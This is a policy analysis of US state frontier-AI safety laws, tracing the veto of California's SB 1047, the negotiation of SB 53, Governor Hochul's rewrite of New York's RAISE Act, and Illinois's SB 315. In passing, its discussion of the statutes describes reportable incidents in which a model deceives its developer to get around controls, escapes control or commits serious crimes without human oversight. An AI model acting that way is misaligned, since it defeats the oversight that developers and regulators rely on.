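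AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, spoke against it. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would not need a licence. The professors sent the letter to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers three weeks before the final votes.

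Other supporters included Elon Musk and leading members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Its president, Fran Drescher, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, as did actor Mark Hamill and director J.J. Abrams. The union already saw AI causing harm in its own industry and argued for regulation that would bring accountability and transparency. The mix of supporters and opponents makes it hard to describe the fight as the technology industry against everyone else.

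Money may have helped the bill's opponents, though it's hard to say how much. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, but that total covered dozens of other measures. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall, including Ron Conway, who opposed SB 1047. Still, Newsom did not always side with the industry. The same year, he signed a bill to restrict addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of two technology trade groups.

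### The rival polls

Both sides commissioned polls, which gave opposite results. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) polls the public about AI risks. Its *New Poll* found 59% of California voters in favour of the bill and 20% against in July, and its *Poll* found 65% in favour and 25% against in August. The California Chamber of Commerce surveyed likely voters between 9 and 12 August and found that more opposed the bill than supported it.

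In its *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024), the Chamber told respondents that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars if they didn't follow "orders from state bureaucrats." The reference to an agency had some basis, because the bill still included the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener removed a few days later. The claim about startups was badly misleading, since the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chamber also told respondents that such rules might drive companies out of California, and its question included no argument for the bill.

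AIPI's wording leaned the other way, at least in July. In one question, AIPI (2024) asked about safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", a goal few people would oppose, and 74% supported them. Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, surveyed 1,136 voters in mid-September and reported majority support for regulating AI, but it too had an interest in the result.

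The most informative poll is probably the one AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, because it gave respondents arguments from both sides. More than six in ten voters supported the bill, about two and a half times as many as opposed it, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Most respondents had probably not thought much about SB 1047 before the poll, so the result is better evidence that voters want safety rules in general than that they felt strongly about the bill. But there's little sign that Newsom was following public opinion when he vetoed it.

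### What legislators could have known when they voted

Newsom avoided saying before the floor votes whether he would sign the bill. He gave his clearest early warning at an AI summit in San Francisco on 29 May 2024, eight days after the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1. "If we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase the shiny object," he said, California could end up in a perilous position. *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI* (White, 2024) described the speech as a signal to Democratic legislators. But Newsom also said that the technology's inventors were themselves asking for regulation, and he deflected a question about SB 1047.

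In mid-August, as the House Democrats asked for a veto, Newsom's spokesperson said only that he would evaluate the bill "on its merits". Legislators could also consider his 2023 veto of a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required human operators in heavy driverless trucks. By the final votes on 28 and 29 August, a member could reasonably have thought a veto likely, but Newsom had not said what he would do. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* called the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year and reported that critics had put more of their hopes in him with each vote. That account appeared after the veto, when the outcome would have looked more predictable than in August.

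Newsom's most revealing remarks about SB 1047 came on 17 September, twenty days after the Assembly had passed it and too late to influence the votes. At Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he said, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical", worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, and distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) also quoted him as saying, "I can't solve for everything."

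In his veto message, Newsom again distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks and briefly raised a concern about curtailing innovation, but he did not mention open-source developers. At Dreamforce in September, he had worried that the bill would discourage too many people. Now he gave its failure to cover smaller models as a reason to reject it. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a bill can burden companies it shouldn't while missing others it should cover. But the Dreamforce remarks are probably a better guide to his thinking, because they fit what he had said in May and what opponents of the bill had been telling him.

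Newsom may also have been undecided until late in September. At Dreamforce he described standing backstage while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told an interviewer days before the veto that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, legislators could hardly have been sure of the outcome a month earlier.

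The timing gives only limited support to the brake hypothesis. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 before Newsom's warning in May, and support then fell as a veto came to look more likely. If members had felt freer to vote yes because they expected Newsom to stop the bill, one might have expected support to hold steady or grow. But lobbying against the bill also intensified during those months, so the decline can't rule the hypothesis out.

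### Wiener's response

Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. He said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed such input "when there was time to make changes to the bill". He told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill was going through the Legislature. This is only Wiener's account, but it fits the public record of those months, in which Newsom gave general warnings and no list of demands. Wiener could write amendments to meet Anthropic's objections because Anthropic had put them in a letter, but he had much less information about what Newsom would sign.

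On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li and other academics would help the state develop rules for AI. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, found it ironic that he had chosen outspoken critics of SB 1047 for the job. Li, who had founded an AI company, replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people building AI.

The Legislature never voted on an override, and the Assembly's original majority would have been too small to pass one. The two-year session formally ended on 30 November, according to the California State Assembly (2024). In his statement on the veto, Wiener said he looked forward to working with Newsom's group in the Legislature the following year, and he did not call for an override.

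## How did SB 53 win the signature that SB 1047 was refused?

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Senator Wiener had left out the earlier bill's limits on training and releasing models and kept mainly its disclosure requirements. He based the new rules on a report that Newsom had commissioned, and he negotiated the last changes with Newsom's administration before the final votes.

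### The governor's experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom enlisted academics who became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

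The report endorsed no particular bill. It argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report's comparison of AI companies with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI companies also know more about their products' risks than anyone else. The report therefore favoured public disclosure of safety information, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, independent evaluation, and protection for employees who report dangerous conduct, even when that conduct is legal.

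Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that these recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed. They did match on safety plans, outside checks and whistleblower protections, all of which SB 1047 had covered. But the article also noted that the report had no serious discussion of legal liability.

The report was also relevant to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence. A passage in Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* states that evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks, and of possible loss of control, had grown even since the March draft. Newsom's own experts were now telling him that the risks deserved attention.

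### From a narrow bill to a transparency bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 before the report came out but added safety rules only afterward. The version that passed the Senate dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the California Chamber of Commerce took no position on it. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, recounts that Wiener said early in the year that he was closely monitoring the group's work. When he expanded the bill in July, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report had perhaps given him the green light.

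This timing let Wiener present the new rules as the advice of Newsom's own experts. It also left legislators little time to study them. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, complained that the privacy committee had been given about a week to review the material. The committee staff's analysis ran to 53 pages.

The committee's hearing on 16 July is the clearest public evidence that Wiener was writing the bill with Newsom in mind. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he said that "given the veto" he needed to make sure the administration would be "on board", and that talks had begun. Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, supported SB 53 that day but told Wiener to look at the governor's message "to make sure that he can support it also."

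Wiener told the committee that SB 53 was about transparency, not liability. At the same hearing he called SB 1047 "a well constructed bill", so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind about the stricter approach. He was evidently trying to write a bill Newsom would sign.

### The amendments of August and September

On 29 August, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold. Its chair, Buffy Wicks, announced the changes without explanation while reading out decisions on 261 bills, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). She described the changes to many other bills, including some of Wiener's, as the author's amendments, but not those to SB 53, so the committee may have imposed them on him. The transcript does not indicate who asked for them.

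On 5 September, Wiener amended the bill again:

- **Oversight:** The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the Legislature each year. Incident reports would go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general.
- **Internal use:** Developers would no longer publish risk assessments of models that they used only inside the company. They would send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, normally every three months.
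- **Whistleblowers:** Contractors lost their protection, which left out the outside experts whom companies hire to test or audit models.
- **Smaller developers:** Companies above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold gained a light duty to publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses.

Because these changes were substantial, the bill had to go back to the privacy committee, which held a hearing on 11 September, the day before the Assembly's final vote. The committee allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. By then, members had little opportunity to rewrite what Wiener had negotiated.

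### How the two bills compare

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, after the July hearing | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
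| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent threats | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent threats |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Disclosure only, in the text of 2 September | No rule |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm |
| Maximum penalties | For the gravest violations, 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

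The signed law requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough for it to deploy a model. The framework must also cover cybersecurity, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. The law sets no standard for any of these, so a company with a weak framework could comply as long as it described the framework honestly and followed it.

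The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes harm from information that people could already find elsewhere. This exclusion reflects the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds beyond that of older technologies.

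SB 53's incident-reporting rules are narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only once it has led to death or injury. Regulators may therefore learn of a serious security failure too late to prevent the harm. However, even if no one has been hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first.

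The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer just above the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue for a violation, and a larger company would pay a smaller share.

### Which changes came from the governor's office?

Newsom's administration took part in negotiating the September amendments, but nobody at the hearings said which changes it had requested. Wiener says in the transcript of the second hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), that he worked with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the final round of amendments to negotiations with stakeholders and the administration. After the signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" in the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom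 signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

Any claim that Newsom's staff asked for a specific change is therefore an inference, and some are better supported than others. The best supported one concerns a new clause on federal rules. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill included a much narrower version, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least as strict. Newsom specifically praised this clause when he signed the bill.

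Moving duties away from the attorney general also looks like a change a governor would want, since Californians elect the attorney general separately and the two agencies that gained the duties answer to the governor. But companies may have disliked the attorney general's power to widen the law just as much.

The case for blaming Newsom for the removal of the audits is weaker. The California Chamber of Commerce had publicly objected to them in July, and legislators removed them a week before the September amendments. The Chamber had also asked that month for narrower definitions and leniency for good-faith mistakes, and it got at least part of both. Newsom's staff may have backed these requests, but the trade groups had enough reason to make them without his support.

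### What the companies wanted

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after giving SB 1047 only cautious approval a year earlier. In a letter to the committee, Anthropic noted that it and other large developers already did most of what the bill required. It still wanted a law because competition could lead companies to cut back on voluntary safety work and disclosure. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told The Hill that the law achieved transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates."

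The positions of OpenAI and Meta are less clear. GovTech listed them among the bill's most vocal opponents, but neither was on the committee's list of registered opponents. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. Transformer reported that companies were mostly making their complaints in Wiener's office. OpenAI and Meta seem to have resisted the bill in private and accepted it once it passed. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and Meta called the law "a positive step".

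Trade groups were more openly hostile. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but did not get it. They also complained that the revenue threshold exempted small companies with dangerous models, and quoted the working group's warning that thresholds based on developer size could miss firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress later urged Newsom to veto the bill, even though some large AI companies were members of these groups.

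Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, praised some of SB 53's provisions for startups. But he objected to any state regulation of how companies develop AI, so no amendment that kept the bill's purpose could have satisfied him.

### Why Newsom said he signed

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the working group's report had given the state "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and that SB 53 built on it. He argued that California could offer a model for others while the country lacked a comprehensive federal policy. He also asked the Legislature to align the law with any future federal standards, as long as it kept California's "high bar".

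Two of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, which covers only the largest models and regulates them regardless of how they are used. The Department of Technology can recommend better criteria for which models the law covers, such as their capabilities, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Newsom mentioned neither problem when he signed SB 53, so it seems unlikely that either decided his veto of SB 1047. The bigger difference between the bills was how much they required of developers.

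### Influence before the vote

Wiener made some changes to SB 53 through ordinary bargaining over the text with the administration. Anticipated reaction, in which legislators adapt a bill before the governor asks, is harder to see because it produces no amendments. The 2024 veto had already led Wiener to leave a release ban, a shutdown requirement and new liability out of SB 53, so Newsom did not have to demand their removal.

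The wide margin in the final votes of September 2025 measures support for a text that Wiener had already softened for the governor. SB 53 could win votes both from legislators who regretted losing SB 1047's provisions and from those who were glad to see them go. The votes therefore don't show how many members would have preferred a stricter bill, and they are weak evidence of how far the Legislature would have gone without the governor's influence.

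Members also had good reason to expect the governor to sign SB 53. Around the start of September, Dean Ball, the researcher who had criticised SB 1047, put the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month at roughly 75%. Because a yes vote was likely to change the law, it is better evidence that members supported the bill's contents than a yes vote on a bill they expected the governor to veto.

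Wiener had already won majorities in both chambers for a much stricter bill, so he mainly lacked the governor's signature. But Newsom was only one reason for the softening. Irwin shared his worry about driving innovation out of the state, and a milder bill was easier for Democrats like her to support. Industry lobbying and the working group's emphasis on transparency also contributed.

### Did the veto weaken the law or improve it?

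On one reading, California lost a year and its strongest protections, the shutdown requirement and the release ban, because of the veto. Transformer argued that without the audits, enforcement relied more on trust than on verification and would depend heavily on insiders speaking up. The loss of protection for contractors makes this worse, since outside testers are among those most likely to notice a problem.

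On the other reading, the extra year produced a better-founded law that is more likely to last. It is based on a report by experts who included a prominent opponent of SB 1047, and a leading developer supported it. It also turns voluntary promises into legal duties, which is a gain even if companies were already keeping most of them. New York and Illinois have since borrowed much of its text.

The argument that SB 53 had better foundations fits the July version, which closely followed the working group's report, better than it fits the later changes. Legislators cut the audits even though the group had favoured independent evaluation. They also raised the bill's company-size threshold fivefold, after the group had warned against using such thresholds. The group's leaders said only that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

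The claim about durability is more convincing, because large developers have less reason to fight for the repeal of a law they can tolerate. Such a law may also be easier to expand. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for outside organisations to assess AI models and created a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Rules for auditors don't oblige developers to hire one, but they would make it easier for the Legislature to restore the audit requirement that SB 53 lost.

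## What did Governor Hochul change in the RAISE Act after it passed?

Hochul removed the RAISE Act's ban on deploying dangerous models, cut its maximum penalties by 90%, and limited its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In return, she accepted a few provisions that California's law lacks, including a new state office that can write further disclosure rules. The bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had already softened it by removing its independent audits three days before the vote.

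### What the sponsors removed before the vote

According to MultiState, Bores's memo introducing the bill said AI developers should be required to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. By the time both chambers voted on 12 June 2025, the bill no longer required the third-party review or protected those employees.

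Both provisions stayed in the bill until the final two weeks. Open States, a legislative database, lists amended versions of the bill on 3 June and 9 June. The 3 June text, published by the New York State Senate, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted documents where necessary. The auditor would have reported on the company's internal controls and any failures to comply, and the company would have had to publish a redacted copy. The 9 June text, which the legislature passed, had no audit requirement.

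The sponsors also deleted a section protecting employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a serious risk, even if the company had broken no law. A company that retaliated against an employee could have owed them up to $10,000. Bores, quoted by MultiState, said New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of this conduct. That may be right for ordinary employees, but employment law is harder to apply to unpaid advisers.

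Other changes on 9 June drew less attention:

- A company planning to train its first frontier model no longer had to write a safety protocol before it started.
- Courts lost the power to hold related companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.
- A developer became harder to blame for what other people did with its model. Under the earlier text, it was enough that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the later one, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in a harm that it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
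- A safety protocol no longer had to be specific enough for an outsider to check easily whether the developer was following it.

One amendment strengthened the bill by requiring developers to send their safety protocols and incident reports to the attorney general as well as to the state's emergency services division.

It is unclear who asked for the cuts. Technology companies were lobbying hard that month, and the sponsors needed their colleagues' votes as well as the governor's signature, so the loss of the audit isn't good evidence that the sponsors were writing the bill for Hochul. Gounardes, at least, still wanted outside checks, and in May 2026 he introduced a separate bill on third-party verification of AI developers' compliance. The bill tracker Smith & Moses (2026) lists a companion bill in the Assembly. Gounardes's bill was still in its first committee in late July, according to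 FastDemocracy's *Relates to third party verification of compliance with transparency and safety requirements* (2026).

### What the legislature passed

The version that passed the Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22 still required more than disclosure from large developers. They had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they could not deploy a model that would create such a risk.

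The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill therefore did not cover most everyday complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or bad medical advice.

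Suppose a developer's tests showed that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The developer would have had to add safeguards until the remaining risk was reasonable. If it couldn't, it would have had to withhold the model from customers and from its own staff, except for purposes such as further development and testing. It would also have had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

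The bill did not define "unreasonable". Courts apply the same word to doctors, drivers and manufacturers, but they have long experience judging what is reasonable in those roles. No court had yet decided how much risk of catastrophe a frontier developer may reasonably take. A company would have had to guess, and could have faced a $10 million penalty if a court disagreed.

### From the vote to the signature

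Hochul signed the bill ten days after the legislature delivered it on 9 December, so most of the bargaining took place in the six months before her time limit for acting on it began.

Both sides used the time to argue their case. A New York State Senate page promoting the bill cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. This was a good argument for the bill, because it came from a company the bill would regulate and concerned a harm the bill addressed. Other examples on the page, such as scams run from Cambodia and surveillance of citizens in China, were real misuses of American models but less relevant, because the bill would have done little about them.

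Technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, according to the sponsors' statement in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The statement does not break down the spending, and the sponsors had an interest in portraying their opponents as rich and powerful.

According to MultiState, Hochul initially threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. Bores then negotiated a compromise with her that used much of the California text but kept several provisions from the original bill. If the account of her threat is accurate, she made some concessions, since the final law is stricter than California's in several respects.

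Parts of the replacement still read like a copy of California's SB 53. The opening of the follow-up bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), lists wildfire forecasting among the benefits AI could bring to New Yorkers. That example would be more natural in California and was presumably carried over.

In the memorandum accompanying her signature, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the deployment ban, which depended on an undefined idea of unreasonable risk, and of the duty to have "appropriate" safeguards. The replacement is more specific about documentation, listing ten subjects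 that a developer's safety framework must cover.

But the agreement removed the ban altogether, although the legislature could have defined unreasonable risk or had a state agency define it. Companies now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and describe their decision. Concern about vague wording doesn't explain the lower penalties either, so Hochul evidently wanted a law that demanded less of developers as well as a clearer one.

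### The passed bill and the final law

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | Final law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Mostly weakened |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs; some distilled models | Above 10²⁶ operations at any cost; no separate rule for distilled models | Mixed |
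| Deployment of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Removed |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer sets its own and must follow them | Weakened |
| Models used only inside the company | Ban and safeguards apply | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Weakened |
| Size of harm addressed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Strengthened |
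| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Kept and extended |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable once it causes death or injury | Weakened |
| Public risk information | Safety protocol | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Strengthened |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
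| Court orders to stop a violation | Attorney general can seek them | No such clause | Removed |
| Oversight | Attorney general and emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general still sues | Added |
| Filing and fees | None | Disclosure statement every two years; developers pay the office's costs | Added |
| Effective date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 | Delayed |

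Removing the deployment ban matters most for the pace of AI development because the ban was the bill's only direct limit on what a company could do with a finished model. A developer that finds a serious danger in its tests can now release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allows this and it publishes an honest summary of the assessment. The attorney general can't ask a court to stop the release under the RAISE Act. Other laws may offer a route to a court order, but that route would be harder to use against a developer that had complied with the law written for its product.

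### Weaker incident reports behind the same deadline

The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is the clearest example of a provision that stayed in the law but became much weaker. The sponsors' statement lists it as an advantage over California, which allows 15 days, but the final law greatly narrows which incidents a developer must report.

If a foreign government stole a model's weights and the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, the June version would have required the developer to report it within 72 hours of learning of it. The final law uses SB 53's narrow rule, so the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it has led to death or injury. A slower deadline that covered more incidents could well give the state more warning.

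The final law does add one valuable category, also taken from SB 53, covering models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, even if nobody has been hurt. The June version's "critical failure" of a developer's controls might have included such a case, but the new wording is clearer.

### Which companies gained and lost

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the final law uses a developer's revenue instead of its computing to decide which duties apply. This helps companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A start-up that spent $400 million on training and took in $50 million from customers would have had every duty under the June version. Under the final law, it has only lighter ones, such as publishing basic facts about each model and reporting serious incidents. The attorney general can seek the law's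 civil penalties only from large developers, so there is little to make smaller ones comply with these lighter duties.

In other ways the final law is broader. Unlike SB 1047, which had a $100 million floor, it sets no minimum training cost, so a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations stays covered even if computing becomes much cheaper. The count of operations also includes later fine-tuning, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model rather than when it finishes.

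The final law also gives the public more information about each model by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their assessments and the results. According to the Senate's page on the original bill, companies would have published their risk evaluations, but the text required them only to publish a safety protocol and keep records of their tests. The published summaries may not be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat a test, as those records would have been.

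### The new office

The new office in the Department of Financial Services is the sponsors' most important gain. It will receive incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risks, and it will publish a yearly report on AI safety starting in 2028. Developers will pay its costs, so it should depend less on the state budget than an ordinary agency.

The office can also require further reporting or publication if it decides this would help safety and transparency. For example, it could make developers send it their safety frameworks or file a follow-up report after an incident. New York's legislators would not have to vote on each new disclosure rule. California gives no agency a comparable power. The power covers only disclosure, and the law does not let the office bring back the deployment ban.

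How much the office does will depend partly on the governor, who appoints the superintendent of financial services. The June version sent incident reports directly to the attorney general, whom New Yorkers elect separately. The new office only has to consider passing them on. As with the similar change to SB 53, a governor would want this arrangement, although there is no direct evidence that Hochul asked for it.

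### The second vote

On 28 January 2026, the Senate passed the follow-up bill 58–1, the same count as in June. Two senators were excused (New York State Senate, 2026). The Rules Committee had approved the bill 19–0 eight days earlier, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to PRIA's tracker page, *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*.

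In January, the only senator to vote no was Mark Walczyk, a Republican. Jeremy Cooney, the only opponent in June, was presiding over the chamber and presumably voted yes. The official New York State Senate transcript contains no debate on the bill and no explanation from Walczyk. He also cast the only no vote on five other bills that afternoon, so his vote on this one is probably weak evidence of his views on AI.

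The list of sponsors changed more than the vote count. Thirteen senators, including Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, had signed on to the original bill by the time it reached the floor. Only Gounardes sponsored the replacement. Senators can win less credit for sponsoring a bill that carries out an agreement with the governor, especially one that weakens a popular measure.

Almost the whole Senate voted for a ban on deploying dangerous models and then, seven and a half months later, voted to repeal it. Some senators may have preferred the milder text from the start, and others may have accepted it to get Hochul's signature. The matching vote counts don't distinguish the two groups, but they show that a strict bill can pass 58–1 even if senators have very little determination to keep it strict.

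Legislators also had an unusually easy way to keep the ban. Hochul had already signed the original bill, so the ban would have stayed in the law if either chamber had not passed the amendments, with no need for the two-thirds majorities of an override.

Breaking their bargain with Hochul would still have hurt legislative leaders, because a governor who had been tricked in this way would be unlikely to sign another bill on a promise of later changes. Legislators who cared about dozens of other bills had good reason to keep their word. The January vote is better evidence that they put their working relationship with the governor ahead of the ban than that they disliked the ban.

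The original bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it. According to PRIA's timeline, the legislature did not deliver the replacement to her until 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March, so New York's deployment ban was apparently in force for eight days. That was too short to have much practical effect, but it made the ban the only restraint provision from any of the four bills to become active law.

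### How common are chapter amendments?

Chapter amendments are a routine part of lawmaking in New York, so nobody in the chamber would have found the treatment of RAISE strange. In the transcript of 28 January, the RAISE replacement is one of a run of seventeen bills, at least ten of which revised laws that the legislature had passed in 2025. The share over a whole year is lower, because the legislature takes up many of the previous year's agreements in January.

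Of these follow-up bills, not counting RAISE's, four passed 59–0, four passed 58–1, and one, sponsored by Senator Leroy Comrie, passed 37–22. Senators can therefore oppose a chapter amendment when they want to, and Republicans who had supported the stricter RAISE bill chose not to oppose its replacement.

People who work in Albany expect such changes and plan for them. In 2026, after the legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, a bill against using customers' personal data to set individual prices, O'Donnell Solutions told readers that talks on a chapter amendment were likely "to address industry concerns", including an exemption for financial services. If an outside firm could predict this soon after the vote, experienced legislators could presumably predict it beforehand. Those voting on the RAISE Act in June 2025 would have had good reason to think its text might change, although they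 couldn't have known which parts Hochul would remove.

### Is it a good way to make law?

MultiState describes chapter amendments as ranging from technical adjustments to "significant dilutions" of what the legislature approved. The practice is easy to defend for technical adjustments, because a governor can have a drafting mistake in an otherwise good bill corrected without vetoing it and making the sponsors start again the next year.

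Negotiating changes after passage is harder to defend when the change is as large as the one to RAISE, which replaced the entire article. The parties settled the new terms in private, after the public debate and vote. Members could then accept or reject the result but had little chance to change it. The June vote recorded senators' positions on a ban that never took lasting effect. In California, by contrast, Wiener made his concessions on SB 53 before the final votes, so legislators voted on the text that became law.

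Defenders can reply that New York's legislature voted on the changes and could have refused them. They can also note that the sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, called the signed law "an enormous win". That praise deserves some caution, since politicians rarely admit to settling for less. But the sponsors did get a new office and a faster reporting deadline from a governor who had reportedly offered them California's text or nothing.

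In this case, the procedure did not save time compared with a veto. New York's law takes effect more than eighteen months after the legislature passed RAISE, while California's took effect sixteen months after the legislature passed SB 1047, even though Newsom vetoed that bill and Wiener had to write another. Much of New York's delay came from the new effective date, which MultiState notes will give developers a year of experience with California's rules before New York's begin.

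## When have governors gone as far as their legislatures, or further?

Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 as Illinois legislators had passed it, including yearly audits that the laws of California and New York don't require. Governor Newsom went further than California's legislature in November 2026, when his administration proposed giving the state power to shut down dangerous AI models in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. California's legislators have not yet voted on these proposals.

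### Illinois: signed as passed

Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, less than six weeks after the legislature passed it. The Illinois constitution lets a governor return a bill with specific recommendations for change, an option that neither Newsom nor Hochul has. Pritzker did not use it, so the law is the text that legislators voted for. His staff may have obtained changes before the final votes, as Newsom's did with SB 53, and it is unclear how much they contributed to the drafting. But if Pritzker had objected to the audits, he could still have asked legislators to remove them after the bill passed.

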